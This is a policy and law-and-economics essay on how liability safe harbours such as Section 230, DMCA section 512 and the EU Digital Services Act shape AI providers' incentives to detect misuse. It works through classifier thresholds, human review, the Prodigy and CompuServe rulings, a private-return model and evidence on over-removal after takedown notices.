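# How liability safe harbours affect AI providers' incentives to detect misuse

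## What is a liability safe harbour, and what counts as proactive detection?

A liability safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The best-known examples protect hosts, services that store or display material their users supply. If a forum post defames someone, the victim can sue the author but often cannot sue the forum. *Design Principles for Intermediary Liability Laws* (van Hoboken and Keller, 2019) traces these rules to the 1990s, when plaintiffs began suing internet companies over their users' behaviour and the law on who was responsible was unclear. Legislators in the United States and Europe adopted safe harbours as a compromise, to limit harm without stifling free expression or a young industry.

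AI providers are the companies that develop AI models or offer them to users. Some people use chatbots to write malware or plan fraud, and the provider is often the only party able to notice. Whether it looks for misuse depends partly on the legal consequences of finding it. Depending on its conditions, a safe harbour can reward a provider for looking, make no difference, or expose it to more legal risk.

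### Four types of safe harbour

The simplest design is near-unconditional immunity, modelled on Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under paragraph (c)(1), no court may treat a host as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This immunity doesn't depend on what the host knows, so a host that reads a complaint about a defamatory post and leaves the post up is as protected as one that never heard of it. The immunity doesn't affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress also excluded certain sex-trafficking claims. It covers only information provided by others. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of material counts as a provider of it, so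 it is uncertain whether a chatbot's answers qualify.

Dickinson (2021), in *Rebooting Internet Immunity*, accepts the practical case for this immunity, since no large platform could review everything its users post. He objects that it also protects online companies from claims of negligence and defective design that a physical shop would have to answer. Paragraph (c)(1) is roughly neutral for a company deciding whether to search for harm, because searching takes staff time and brings no legal benefit but adds no legal risk.

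Other safe harbours end when the company learns of something unlawful and does nothing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created one in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. A host owes no damages for infringing files that its users store if it knows of neither the infringement nor facts that make it apparent, or if it removes the files expeditiously once it learns of the infringement. The host must also remove material when a copyright owner sends a proper notice, a routine usually called notice and takedown, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

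Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) applies much the same bargain to illegal content of every kind. A notice from a user gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A company that loses this sort of protection can no longer use it as a defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove a claim under ordinary law.

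Good Samaritan clauses are meant to protect companies from liability for searching for or removing harmful material in good faith. Congress wrote one into Section 230 after court rulings made moderation legally risky. Paragraph (c)(2) protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material that the host considers obscene, harassing, excessively violent "or otherwise objectionable". A host can use this protection to defeat a lawsuit by a user whose post it removed.

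Article 7 of the Digital Services Act addresses a different worry, that a host might lose its Article 6 protection by searching for illegal content. In 2019, when the EU had no Good Samaritan rule, van Hoboken and Keller warned that hosts which moderated actively ran this risk. Under Article 7 a host does not become ineligible "solely because" it investigates on its own initiative, provided it acts in good faith and diligently. The word "solely" limits this rule to the search itself. Recital 22 (recitals are the explanatory passages before the articles) lists a host's own investigations among the ways it can acquire actual knowledge, so a host that finds an illegal post and leaves it up loses its protection for that post.

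Finally, compliance-based protection goes to companies that meet a standard, for instance by publishing a safety plan, passing an audit or following a risk framework. Section 512 contains a small example, since it protects a host only if the host has a policy of terminating repeat infringers, tells its users about the policy, reasonably carries it out, and accommodates the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works. Dickinson reports proposals to add similar conditions to Section 230, including one by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes that would make immunity depend on reasonable efforts to prevent unlawful use.

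Van Hoboken and Keller compare standards for a platform's overall conduct to food safety rules that tolerate a certain number of insect parts per million. A regulator judges the whole system and does not punish one-off mistakes. The effect on detection depends on what the standard requires, and a company can qualify without searching for misuse if the standard doesn't require it to.

### What counts as knowledge

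Because liability often depends on what a company knows, lawyers distinguish several states of mind. Actual knowledge is awareness of a specific unlawful item or act, such as an infringing file. "Red flag" knowledge, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers* calls it, is awareness of facts or circumstances that make infringement apparent, even if nobody has confirmed it. A moderator who finds a full copy of a film still in cinemas, in a folder named after it, has arguably seen a red flag. How much red flag knowledge adds in practice is open to dispute. The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy centre that favours a stricter standard for hosts, argues that US courts essentially treat it as actual knowledge and set a very high bar for both.

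Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true, and courts can treat it as knowledge. If the moderator's manager suspects what is in the folder and orders staff not to open it, a court can find that the manager knew, even though nobody looked. General awareness that some users break the law is much weaker than any of these. Every large host has it, and under recital 22 of the Digital Services Act it does not by itself amount to actual knowledge.

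Both statutes also limit duties to monitor, though in different ways. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prohibits authorities from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to seek out signs of illegal activity, though orders about specific cases remain possible. Section 512(m) is narrower, providing only that a host's protection does not depend on monitoring, apart from what the standard technical measures require.

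Van Hoboken and Keller argue for such limits because automated filters are bad at recognising context, such as parody or news reporting, and a host that must check every word will remove too much. Neither rule stops a company from monitoring voluntarily. But a host that searches its files may acquire knowledge it then has to act on, and it may lawfully choose not to search.

### How an AI provider detects misuse

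Proactive detection means searching for harmful use without waiting for a complaint. It matters more for a chatbot than for a forum, because other users can see a harmful forum post and report it. Most chatbot conversations have only one human participant, who will not report their own misuse.

The search for misuse can begin before release. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company tested a tool that lets its model operate a computer, found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, and built new detection methods before launch. After release, the work happens in stages, as an invented example shows.

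A man tells a chatbot that he is writing a thriller about a warehouse worker who wants revenge on the firm that sacked him. On the first evening, he asks for help with the character's motives. On the second, he names a real warehouse near his town and asks when the guards there change shift. On the third, he asks which entrance his hero should use to bring in a gun unnoticed.

Software does the initial screening. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, in which a program compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Classifiers often output just a score. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) instructs a classifier to return the probability, in percent, that a marked passage requests or supplies prohibited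 help with cyberattacks, with 0 for clearly benign and 100 for clearly prohibited. Someone must then choose the score that triggers a flag. If the company sets it at 70, and the thriller conversation scores 10 on the first evening, 35 on the second and 74 on the third, only the third evening produces a flag. The system may also respond immediately. Anthropic, for example, can insert extra instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether.

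A person then reads the conversation. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the surrounding exchanges and the user's behaviour over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes reviewers as often overwhelmed by the volume of cases and the difficulty of applying complex policies consistently. In the thriller conversation, the reviewer may have only a few minutes to read three evenings of text and decide whether the man is a novelist.

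The company most clearly acquires knowledge when an employee reads the conversation and concludes that the man is planning an attack. Before the flag, it was only generally aware that some people misuse chatbots. Whether the flag itself gives the company knowledge is less clear. A score of 74 in a log that nobody has opened is not obviously awareness of anything, although a plaintiff could call it a red flag, and could call a policy of never opening such logs wilful blindness. A hash match is stronger evidence than a score because it ties a specific file to one already identified as illegal. However, the reviewer is checking for breaches of the company's own policy, while the EU rule concerns *illegal* activity or content. Asking about guards' shifts may breach the policy and still be legal.

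The provider may then warn or ban the user. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans users for egregious behaviour in a very limited set of circumstances. Bans are nevertheless common across the industry. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, though that total includes bans for breaching its commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. If the reviewer decides that the thriller is a pretext, the man loses his account, but he can appeal.

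A few cases are reported outside the company. OpenAI investigates further when it sees signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not spelled out target, means and timing. In the warehouse case, the named site and the question about the gun might well be enough for a call to the police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash-matching and 13% from a classifier that looks for images not yet in any database.

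In the last stage, the company can fix the model itself, which has no real equivalent at a host. When its systems flag harmful outputs, Anthropic can change the reward models that score the model's answers in training, or adjust the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. While a forum that deletes a post deals only with that post, a provider that trains its model to recognise requests about a real location thinly disguised as fiction changes the answer for everyone who later makes a similar request, including some people who are writing novels.

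### The two errors

Detection can fail by missing real misuse or by acting against an innocent user. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The company would never have flagged the man with the warehouse questions if the threshold had been 80. A threshold of 30 would have flagged him a day earlier, but it would also have flagged many innocent crime writers.

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve real planning of violence, and a classifier flags 90 of them and one in a thousand of the rest. About 1,000 of its roughly 1,090 flags will concern innocent people. Human review exists largely to sort the 90 from the 1,000, and reviewers also make mistakes.

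Appeals give only a partial view of wrongful bans, because they leave out innocent users who never appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, of which 42,000 succeeded, or about 11%. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. Bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods and the mix of reasons for them may have changed, so the higher reversal rate does not necessarily mean that detection got worse. Missed misuse is even harder to count, because a conversation that nobody flags usually comes to light only if harm follows.

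Safe harbours differ in the liability they attach to these errors. Under Section 230, a host is generally liable for neither. Under notice and takedown, van Hoboken and Keller observe, victims can sue to get content removed but speakers can very rarely sue to get it restored, which pushes hosts towards removal. Section 512 partly offsets this pressure. If a user formally contests a copyright notice and the sender of the notice doesn't go to court, the host must restore the material within 14 business days to keep its protection against the user's claims over the removal.

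Under a knowledge-based rule, a company's legal exposure for missed misuse depends on how far its review went. If the classifier never flags the man, the company knows nothing about him and keeps its protection. If a reviewer reads the conversations from all three evenings and wrongly passes them as fiction, the company has a record showing that its employee had the facts.

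## Why can looking for harm raise a provider's legal risk?

Reviewing material could count against a company in court long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, two New York courts each considered whether an online service was responsible for defamatory statements written by other people. The service that did not review its material won, while the one that moderated its message boards lost the most important argument in its case.

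### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold access to an online library and more than 150 forums. One forum carried *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. In April 1990 the newsletter called a new competitor, Skuttlebut, a "start-up scam" and said a previous employer had "bounced" Robert Blanchard, one of the people behind Skuttlebut. Blanchard and his company, Cubby, sued CompuServe and the newsletter's publisher.

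Defamation law is stricter on publishers than on distributors. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter is liable as if it had written it, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York treated CompuServe as a distributor of a newsletter available on its service. The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly, and CompuServe had no opportunity to read it first. The judge thought CompuServe could no more feasibly examine every publication it carried than a library or newsstand could. He relied on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock only the few he has inspected. The plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone at CompuServe knew of the allegedly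 defamatory statements, so the judge ruled for CompuServe without a trial.

Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as a service for families and compared its control over its bulletin boards to a newspaper's. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, of criminal fraud over a share offering, and called it a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The firm sued Prodigy and used the company's precautions as evidence against it. Prodigy had software that screened every posting for offensive language. It also had "Board Leaders", people under contract to run individual boards, who could delete a message and send its author a prepared explanation. Prodigy answered that it received 60,000 messages a day and could not feasibly review them all by hand.

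In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, decided that Prodigy was a publisher. The judge agreed with the CompuServe ruling and thought that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops and libraries, but that Prodigy had put itself in a different position through its own "policies, technology and staffing decisions". Samson, a lawyer, notes in a summary of the case that the attempt at editorial control was enough, although it came nowhere near covering every message. Prodigy's software looked for bad language, which has little to do with whether a broker committed fraud, yet this screening helped make Prodigy liable for posts alleging fraud.

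The facts of the two cases differed less than their outcomes suggest. CompuServe had hired an outside firm to "manage, review, create, delete, edit and otherwise control" the journalism forum, so someone had the power to edit what appeared there. The court treated that firm as an independent contractor and did not hold CompuServe responsible for its conduct. Prodigy's contracts also stated that Board Leaders were not its agents, but the judge found that the leader of "Money Talk" was its agent because Prodigy supervised Board Leaders closely, with guidelines and a 28-page manual. A cautious lawyer could have advised a host not to moderate or, if it had to, to pay another firm to do it and avoid supervising that firm closely.

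The Prodigy ruling decided less than its reputation suggests. MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that it left for trial whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007), the case ended in a settlement, so no court ordered Prodigy to pay damages. Still, Stratton Oakmont was suing for $200 million, and a host deciding whether to screen messages has to consider the risk of having to defend such a claim as well as the risk of losing it.

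The judge dismissed the fear that other hosts would all give up control of their boards, because he expected the market to compensate a service for its extra control and the extra liability that came with it. Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that the only scholarship he cited for this prediction was a law student's essay, which drew on no economic research.

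### How Congress answered

Representative Chris Cox, a sponsor of what became Section 230, compared the two cases on the House floor in August 1995. He called existing law a "massive disincentive" for the companies best placed to help control the internet (Congressional Record, 1995). The committee report on the bill lists overruling the Prodigy decision among the bill's specific purposes (quoted in Franks's 2024 testimony to Congress).

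Paragraph (c)(1) did this by removing the question that had decided the case, which was whether the host counted as a publisher. Courts may not treat a host as the publisher of a user's message, so it makes no difference whether the host runs screening software or employs people to delete posts. Paragraph (c)(2) dealt with the opposite kind of lawsuit, in which a user sues because the host removed their message.

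In Section 230, Congress gave hosts such as Prodigy more protection than CompuServe had received in court. Under the CompuServe ruling, a host that knew of a libel and kept distributing it could still be liable. Section 230 has no such condition, so it protects both hosts that look for harm and hosts that ignore what they find. One of the statute's stated aims is "to remove disincentives" for the development and use of filtering technology, which is more modest than giving anyone a reason to filter.

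Europe had a similar problem for longer. Under the E-Commerce Directive, the EU's predecessor to the Digital Services Act, a host could lose its exemption by playing an active role in handling users' posts. *The Unreliability of Online Review Mechanisms* describes how this gave customer review sites an incentive not to monitor for fake reviews, although they were best placed to catch them.

### The private return on detection

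The effect of a liability rule on a company's decision to look can be put as a sum of money. The private return on detection is what a company gains or loses by detecting and acting on one more case of misuse:

Private return = (expected legal cost if undetected − expected legal cost if detected) + commercial benefit − cost of detecting and acting

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000 counts as $100. The commercial benefit covers customers won or kept because the service is safer. The costs include software, reviewers' time and handling appeals.

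Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write phishing emails that will cost their victims $1,000. If the provider finds the conversations and bans him, it prevents 80% of the harm on average, or $800. Finding the conversations and acting on them costs the provider $50, and it gains $30 in business from customers who prefer a service with little misuse. These figures are invented to show how the same search can be a good or a bad investment depending on the liability rules.

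| Rule | Legal cost if undetected | Legal cost if detected | Private return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | −$20 |
| Knowledge-based rule | $0 | $100 | −$120 |
| Knowledge-based rule with a Good Samaritan clause that removes the added risk | $0 | $0 | −$20 |
| Strict liability | $1,000 | $200 | +$780 |
| Compliance-based protection, for detection beyond the standard | $0 | $0 | −$20 |

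Society gains $750 from each detection, which is the $800 of averted harm minus the $50 cost. This leaves out the $30, on the assumption that the provider takes that business from a competitor. Searching is therefore well worth it for society, but the provider loses money by searching under four of the five rules.

Under full immunity, the law doesn't affect the decision, and the provider compares $30 of business with $50 of cost. The knowledge-based rule discourages detection more. The provider owes nothing if it never learns about the phishing, or if it learns and acts properly. But suppose it mishandles one detection in ten, for example because a reviewer mistakes the emails for a marketing exercise or the case sits in a queue for a month. The provider then had knowledge and failed to act, and each such failure costs it $1,000. This adds $100 to the expected cost of every detection, which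 the provider can avoid entirely by not looking.

Courts can reduce the legal advantage of not looking for harm by treating wilful blindness as knowledge, but that doctrine applies only to a company that already suspects something. A provider that never built a classifier to detect misuse has no particular conversation to suspect.

### A penalty removed, no reward added

A Good Samaritan clause raises the return on searching from −$120 to −$20. It removes a $100 penalty but adds no reward, so a provider that considers only money still does not search. At most, the clause returns the provider to the position it would have under full immunity.

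The clause is enough to make detection profitable for some companies. Without it, a detection must bring in more than $150 of business to be profitable, and with it, more than $50. A provider whose corporate customers insist on a clean service might gain $90 from each detection. It would lose $60 on each one under the knowledge-based rule but make $40 with the clause. Prodigy, with its family subscribers, may have been such a company. The clause makes no difference to a provider with so few customers of this kind that each detection brings in less than $50.

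Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2019), in *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, recommend affirming a Good Samaritan clause in EU law to encourage hosts to monitor diligently. They expect hosts to do some monitoring voluntarily but less than is best for society, partly because of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction. They are wary of going much further because they don't want private companies policing speech on the state's behalf, and because heavy monitoring duties may burden small new entrants most. These are good reasons for caution, but the clause does not remove the externality, because the phishing victims' $800 still does not appear in the provider's accounts.

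How much of the $100 a safe harbour removes also depends on its wording. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act covers only the search itself, so it may leave much of the risk in place if the mishandled detections are cases in which a reviewer had the facts and made the wrong decision. Section 230 removes all of the risk where it applies, because its protection doesn't depend on what the provider knew.

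The commercial benefit can also be negative, since misusers are customers too. If the phisher was going to pay $40 in subscription fees, banning him turns the $30 benefit into a $10 loss, and the return under full immunity falls to −$60. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models this conflict in an online marketplace where some sellers invent products and others copy them illegally. Buyers know which goods are copies and like the low prices, so the copies attract buyers but discourage inventors. The marketplace's incentive to remove the copies depends on which effect is larger, and the paper concludes that this is unclear in advance.

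In the same model, a law that forces the marketplace to screen more carefully can encourage or discourage invention. Inventors face less competition from copies, but if enough buyers leave because the cheap goods are gone, inventors sell less and develop fewer products. The law then makes everyone worse off, including the inventors it was supposed to protect. This is a reason not to assume that more detection is always better, but it applies less well to phishing, where the victims get nothing out of the misuse.

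### Why a fixed standard stops working

Compliance-based protection strongly rewards detection, but only up to the required standard. If a provider keeps its immunity by running an approved set of classifiers, doing so may be worth a great deal, because it would lose that immunity if it stopped. Adding another classifier that would catch more phishing brings no further protection, so the provider again loses $20 on each additional detection.

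*Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Khan and Wright, 2022) shows, in a model of social media regulation, that bigger fines for companies that fall short don't fix this. In the model, a regulator sets a standard for the effort a platform must make against disinformation. The people who spread disinformation learn to get round the standard, so meeting it takes less and less real effort, and only the platform has the data and expertise to keep up with them. No fine for breaking a fixed standard, however large, then produces the best level of effort, because a platform that complies never pays it.

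A standard that becomes stricter after each harmful event does better, because it gives the platform a reason to prevent the next one. But effort reaches the best level only if the regulator demands more after an event than would be ideal. The model is abstract, but its assumption about evasion suits AI misuse well. Someone whose request for phishing emails is refused can rephrase it within seconds, while a regulator may take months to revise a list of approved classifiers.

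### Strict liability and negligence

Of the rules in the table, only strict liability gives a positive return on detection, because only it makes the provider pay for misuse it misses. The provider owes $1,000 if it misses the phisher and still owes $200 if it catches him, so detection saves it $800 in damages.

A negligence rule can lead to the same result. A court might decide that a reasonably careful provider would have caught the phisher, since $50 of effort would have averted $800 of harm, and order a provider that missed him to pay the $800. A provider that caught him would pay nothing, so the private return is again $780. The rules differ over the remaining $200, which the provider pays under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence. According to Spier and Van Loo, in a model by Spier and the economist Xinyu Hua, the two rules lead to the same precautions, but strict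 liability is preferable because the platform then operates at a more efficient scale.

This equivalence depends on courts setting the right standard of care. A judge would have to decide how many conversations a careful provider screens, at what threshold, and with how many reviewers, while the technology changes every few months. If the judge sets the standard too low, negligence becomes another fixed standard, and detection beyond it loses the provider $20. Strict liability avoids the question of fault, but it gives more victims reason to sue, and lawsuits are expensive. Spier and Van Loo cite estimates that victims typically receive less than half of what defendants pay. They would consider strict liability for cases such as child pornography if serious harm remains despite a platform's reasonable precautions, and think a fault-based rule could be adequate for most other cases.

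They use this economic reasoning to argue against the broad immunity of Section 230. Ideally the law would hold the wrongdoer liable, because a fraudster can refrain from fraud for free, while a platform has to pay for software and staff to stop him. But many online wrongdoers are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages, and in those cases a lawsuit can influence only the platform. A second argument against the immunity is that automated monitoring has made large-scale policing practical, which it was not when Congress passed the law.

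Spier and Van Loo find mixed evidence for the usual defence of immunity, that liability would stop companies from innovating. A well-known study of American manufacturers by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that research spending rose with liability risk at low to moderate levels and fell at high ones. This is a reason to doubt that even a little liability would be ruinous. But it provides little evidence of how much liability an AI company could bear, since manufacturing goods is very different from running a chatbot.

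Liability rules also have to avoid repeating the Prodigy mistake of penalising a host for taking precautions. Spier and Van Loo criticise both early rulings for asking what the host had done in the past, because a company could then defend itself by showing it had taken no precautions. They would ask instead whether the platform has the technical and financial capability to prevent the harm. This is an improvement, but capability partly depends on past effort. A provider that has spent three years building a good phishing classifier can hardly deny that it can detect phishing, whereas a provider that spent nothing on detection can still make that claim. The test works only if courts ask what a company of the provider's size and resources could have built.

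### When the victim cannot trace the harm

The +$780 figure is based on the assumption that victims will always sue the right company and win. Khan and Wright report that strict liability can produce the right level of care against oil spills if the authorities can tell which firm caused the spill. But a phishing email doesn't show which chatbot wrote it, so its victims may not know which company to sue.

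Suppose that victims trace only 5% of undetected phishing to the provider. Its expected legal cost for missing the phisher is then $50. If the provider detects him, it has flagged conversations, a reviewer's notes and perhaps a report to the police. The chance that victims trace the remaining $200 of harm to the provider then rises to 50%, so its expected legal cost is $100. The return on detection is $50 − $100 + $30 − $50, or −$70. Strict liability now discourages looking too, because the search produces the evidence that victims need.

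Higher damages are the standard remedy when wrongdoers often escape, and Spier and Van Loo favour them where victims don't know whom to sue. In this example, they make looking for misuse less worthwhile. If courts multiply all damages by 20 to make up for the 95% of cases that nobody traces, the expected cost of missing the phisher rises to $1,000, but the expected cost of catching him rises to $2,000, so the return on looking drops to −$1,020. The remedy works only if courts apply the higher damages to misuse the provider missed, and a provider that found the misuse and acted pays ordinary damages. The return is then +$880. Self-audit protections, which reduce penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, work the same way.

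This objection is weaker for types of misuse where victims can easily see which company was involved, for instance when an attacker leaves his chat history on a computer that the police seize. If harm has a 50% chance of being traced after detection, strict liability encourages providers to look for misuse as long as victims trace more than 12% of the cases that the provider misses.

### When the provider cannot pay

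Legal damages influence a company's decisions only up to the value of its assets. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets fails to detect a cyberattack that does $100 million of damage. If detection would have reduced the damage by 80%, to $20 million, the start-up would still have lost everything, so detection would have saved it nothing. If detection instead had an 80% chance of preventing the attack altogether, it would have saved the start-up an expected $4 million in legal costs and society an expected $80 million.

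Economists call a person or company judgment proof if it could not pay the full damages for the harm it causes. Spier and Van Loo apply the idea to users, whose inability to pay is a reason to make platforms liable. The same idea weakens the case for relying on liability alone when the platform is also small. The problem is worst for rare and catastrophic misuse. Raising the damages does nothing, because a start-up in this position already stands to lose all it has. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less to companies that look for misuse, but insurers would need a way to check how well each company looks.

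### Reputation and people who are not customers

A company may lose far more from a scandal than from a lawsuit. Suppose one case of misuse in a hundred becomes public and costs the provider $5,000 in lost business, and that detection prevents four out of five of these scandals. This adds $40 to the commercial benefit of each detection, which raises the return under full immunity from −$20 to +$20. Under the knowledge-based rule, the return is still negative, at −$80. Here a Good Samaritan clause would change the provider's decision, because avoiding scandals gives the provider a reason to detect misuse that the clause alone does not.

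Market pressure of this kind is the main argument for leaving safety to companies. In work that platforms have cited in court, the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that makers of widely sold products have good reason to make them safe even without liability, because buyers avoid dangerous products and pay more for safe ones. Spier and Van Loo reply that users of online platforms often can't judge the risks. They also argue that a platform will care mostly about users who are undecided about joining, and that these users may value safety less than others do.

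Their more important objection concerns people who are not customers. A celebrity whose face appears in a deepfake video suffers whether or not she has an account with the company. She can't punish the company by leaving, and other users may enjoy the video. Polinsky and Shavell themselves distinguish harm to customers from harm to strangers. Much AI misuse harms strangers. For example, a person who receives a phishing email has usually bought nothing from the company whose model wrote it. Unless the case becomes public, the company may gain almost nothing commercially from protecting that person.

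Concern for reputation can discourage detection. A provider that finds and reports a serious case draws attention to misuse of its own product, while a case that nobody links to the company does not damage its reputation. Some providers publish figures on the accounts they ban, which suggests that they expect credit for looking. That credit depends on readers taking a large number of bans as a sign of vigilance rather than of a dangerous product.

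### When detection harms innocent users

The social gain of $750 leaves out users whom the provider bans by mistake. The earlier classifier for people planning violence flagged about 11 innocent people for every real case. Suppose the phishing classifier is no better, and the provider saves time by banning everyone the classifier flags. If each innocent user loses $70 worth of service, the total loss is $770, which is more than the gain from stopping the phisher. Under strict liability the provider still gains up to $780, minus the business it loses with those accounts, so it has a reason to ban them all.

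Spier and Van Loo show how damages equal to the full harm can lead a platform to remove accounts that are worth keeping. Suppose an account does $40 of harm to others, gives other users $15 of enjoyment and earns the platform $10. The harm exceeds the combined benefit of $25, and a platform that owes $40 in damages will rightly remove the account. Now suppose the account earns the platform $30. The combined benefit is $45, so the account is worth keeping, but the platform still removes it because $30 of revenue doesn't cover $40 of damages. Spier and Van Loo propose damages equal to the harm minus the benefit to other users, which is $25 in this case. The platform then removes the account if it earns $10 and keeps it if it earns $30.

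This gives the right answer in both cases, but a court would have to estimate the monetary value of what strangers gain from an account, and the defendant would have good reason to exaggerate it. Spier and Van Loo accept that the estimate would be imprecise but think it better than setting damages at zero. They also mention the simpler safeguard of requiring platforms to give users notice and an appeal before removing them. This may help the 11 innocent users more than adjusting damages would, since it lets the provider correct its mistakes before anyone has to calculate damages.

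## Do notice-based safe harbours lead hosts to remove too much?

When a host can't easily judge a complaint, removing the material is usually cheaper than keeping it. Suppose a photographer sends a notice about a picture in a user's blog post. The post reviews the photographer's exhibition, so the host thinks the picture is probably lawful, but estimates a 2% chance of losing in court. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, so keeping the picture has an expected cost of up to $3,000. If the host removes it, it loses a few cents of advertising revenue and perhaps the goodwill of one blogger.

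The blogger is unlikely to sue. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) points out that users must meet a high standard to win damages over a removal, and that hosts routinely limit their liability to users in their terms of service. A person who knowingly sends a false notice can also owe damages, but only for losses proven in court. Most hosts told the researchers that such claims were too slow, expensive and uncertain to be worth bringing.

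This asymmetry arises only when the host is unsure whether the picture is lawful. A host that knows it is lawful risks little by ignoring the notice, because the photographer has no valid claim. But finding out may take an hour of a lawyer's time, which costs far more than the blog post earns. An AI provider would face a similar choice if its protection depended on acting on complaints about its users. It would lose one subscription by banning a wrongly accused customer, but could be sued if it kept a real fraudster.

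### Faulty notices, wrongful removals and house rules

Debates about over-removal often confuse faulty notices with wrongful removals. A faulty notice is a complaint that is mistaken, incomplete or dishonest, and it does little damage if the host rejects it. A wrongful removal happens when a host takes down lawful material because of a legal complaint, even if the complaint is valid. For example, a host might delete a whole comment thread because one comment links to a pirated film.

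Hosts also remove a great deal of lawful material under their own rules. A property website that deletes holiday photos is keeping its listings useful, and would do so under any liability law. In practice, it is harder to tell whether liability law influenced a removal, because a host can write broad house rules to avoid having to decide what is legal. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of research on content moderation, describes hosts doing this. It also explains that outsiders struggle to measure mistakes under house rules because they rarely know exactly what the host removed or how it interprets the rule. Nearly all the numerical evidence is therefore about legal complaints, mostly in copyright.

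### How many notices are faulty?

Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of just over 1,800 removal requests from the 108 million that Lumen, a public archive, received over six months in 2013. Law students and the researchers checked each request by hand and doubted the validity of 28.4%. About one request in 25 targeted something that clearly did not match the copyrighted work. One, sent on behalf of the singer Usher, targeted a film called *House of Usher*. Other doubtful requests did not properly identify the work or the disputed material, or targeted uses that might count as fair use, the US exception for purposes such as criticism and parody.

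In a separate sample of more than 1,700 requests to Google's image search, the researchers questioned 70.2%. One person had sent over half of these requests, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the figure was 36.8%.

These figures measure how often notices were faulty, not how often Google removed lawful material, and a badly written request may still point to a pirated film. The count also misses some faults. In 26% of cases in the larger sample, the reviewers could not see the disputed material, often because it was no longer online, and they assumed the request was justified unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected. Google received 99.4% of the notices in the archive for that period and helped fund the research. The researchers say neither of their funders influenced or reviewed it.

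Other samples give very different results. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined requests to remove 9,890 Israeli web addresses from Google's search results, according to a list of studies published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Two-thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. Of the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful. In both studies, one determined person greatly changed the overall figure, so an average rate of faulty notices is a poor guide to what a particular host will receive.

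### What hosts do with doubtful notices

A faulty notice causes a wrongful removal only if the host acts on it. Urban and colleagues confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts, other online services and notice senders. Most services said they erred towards removal when unsure, and four said they complied with every request. One explained that "the process forces you to try to stay out of making judgment calls". At another, senior staff met every two weeks to decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving wrongly targeted material up.

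Hosts with loyal communities and manageable numbers of notices were more willing to refuse them, because users who felt badly treated might move to a competitor. One small team would write to a sender to explain that the material looked like fair use, but removed it anyway if the sender insisted. These interviews are good evidence of how legal risk affects decisions, but not of how many decisions are wrong, since a host that accepts every notice makes no mistakes if all the notices are valid.

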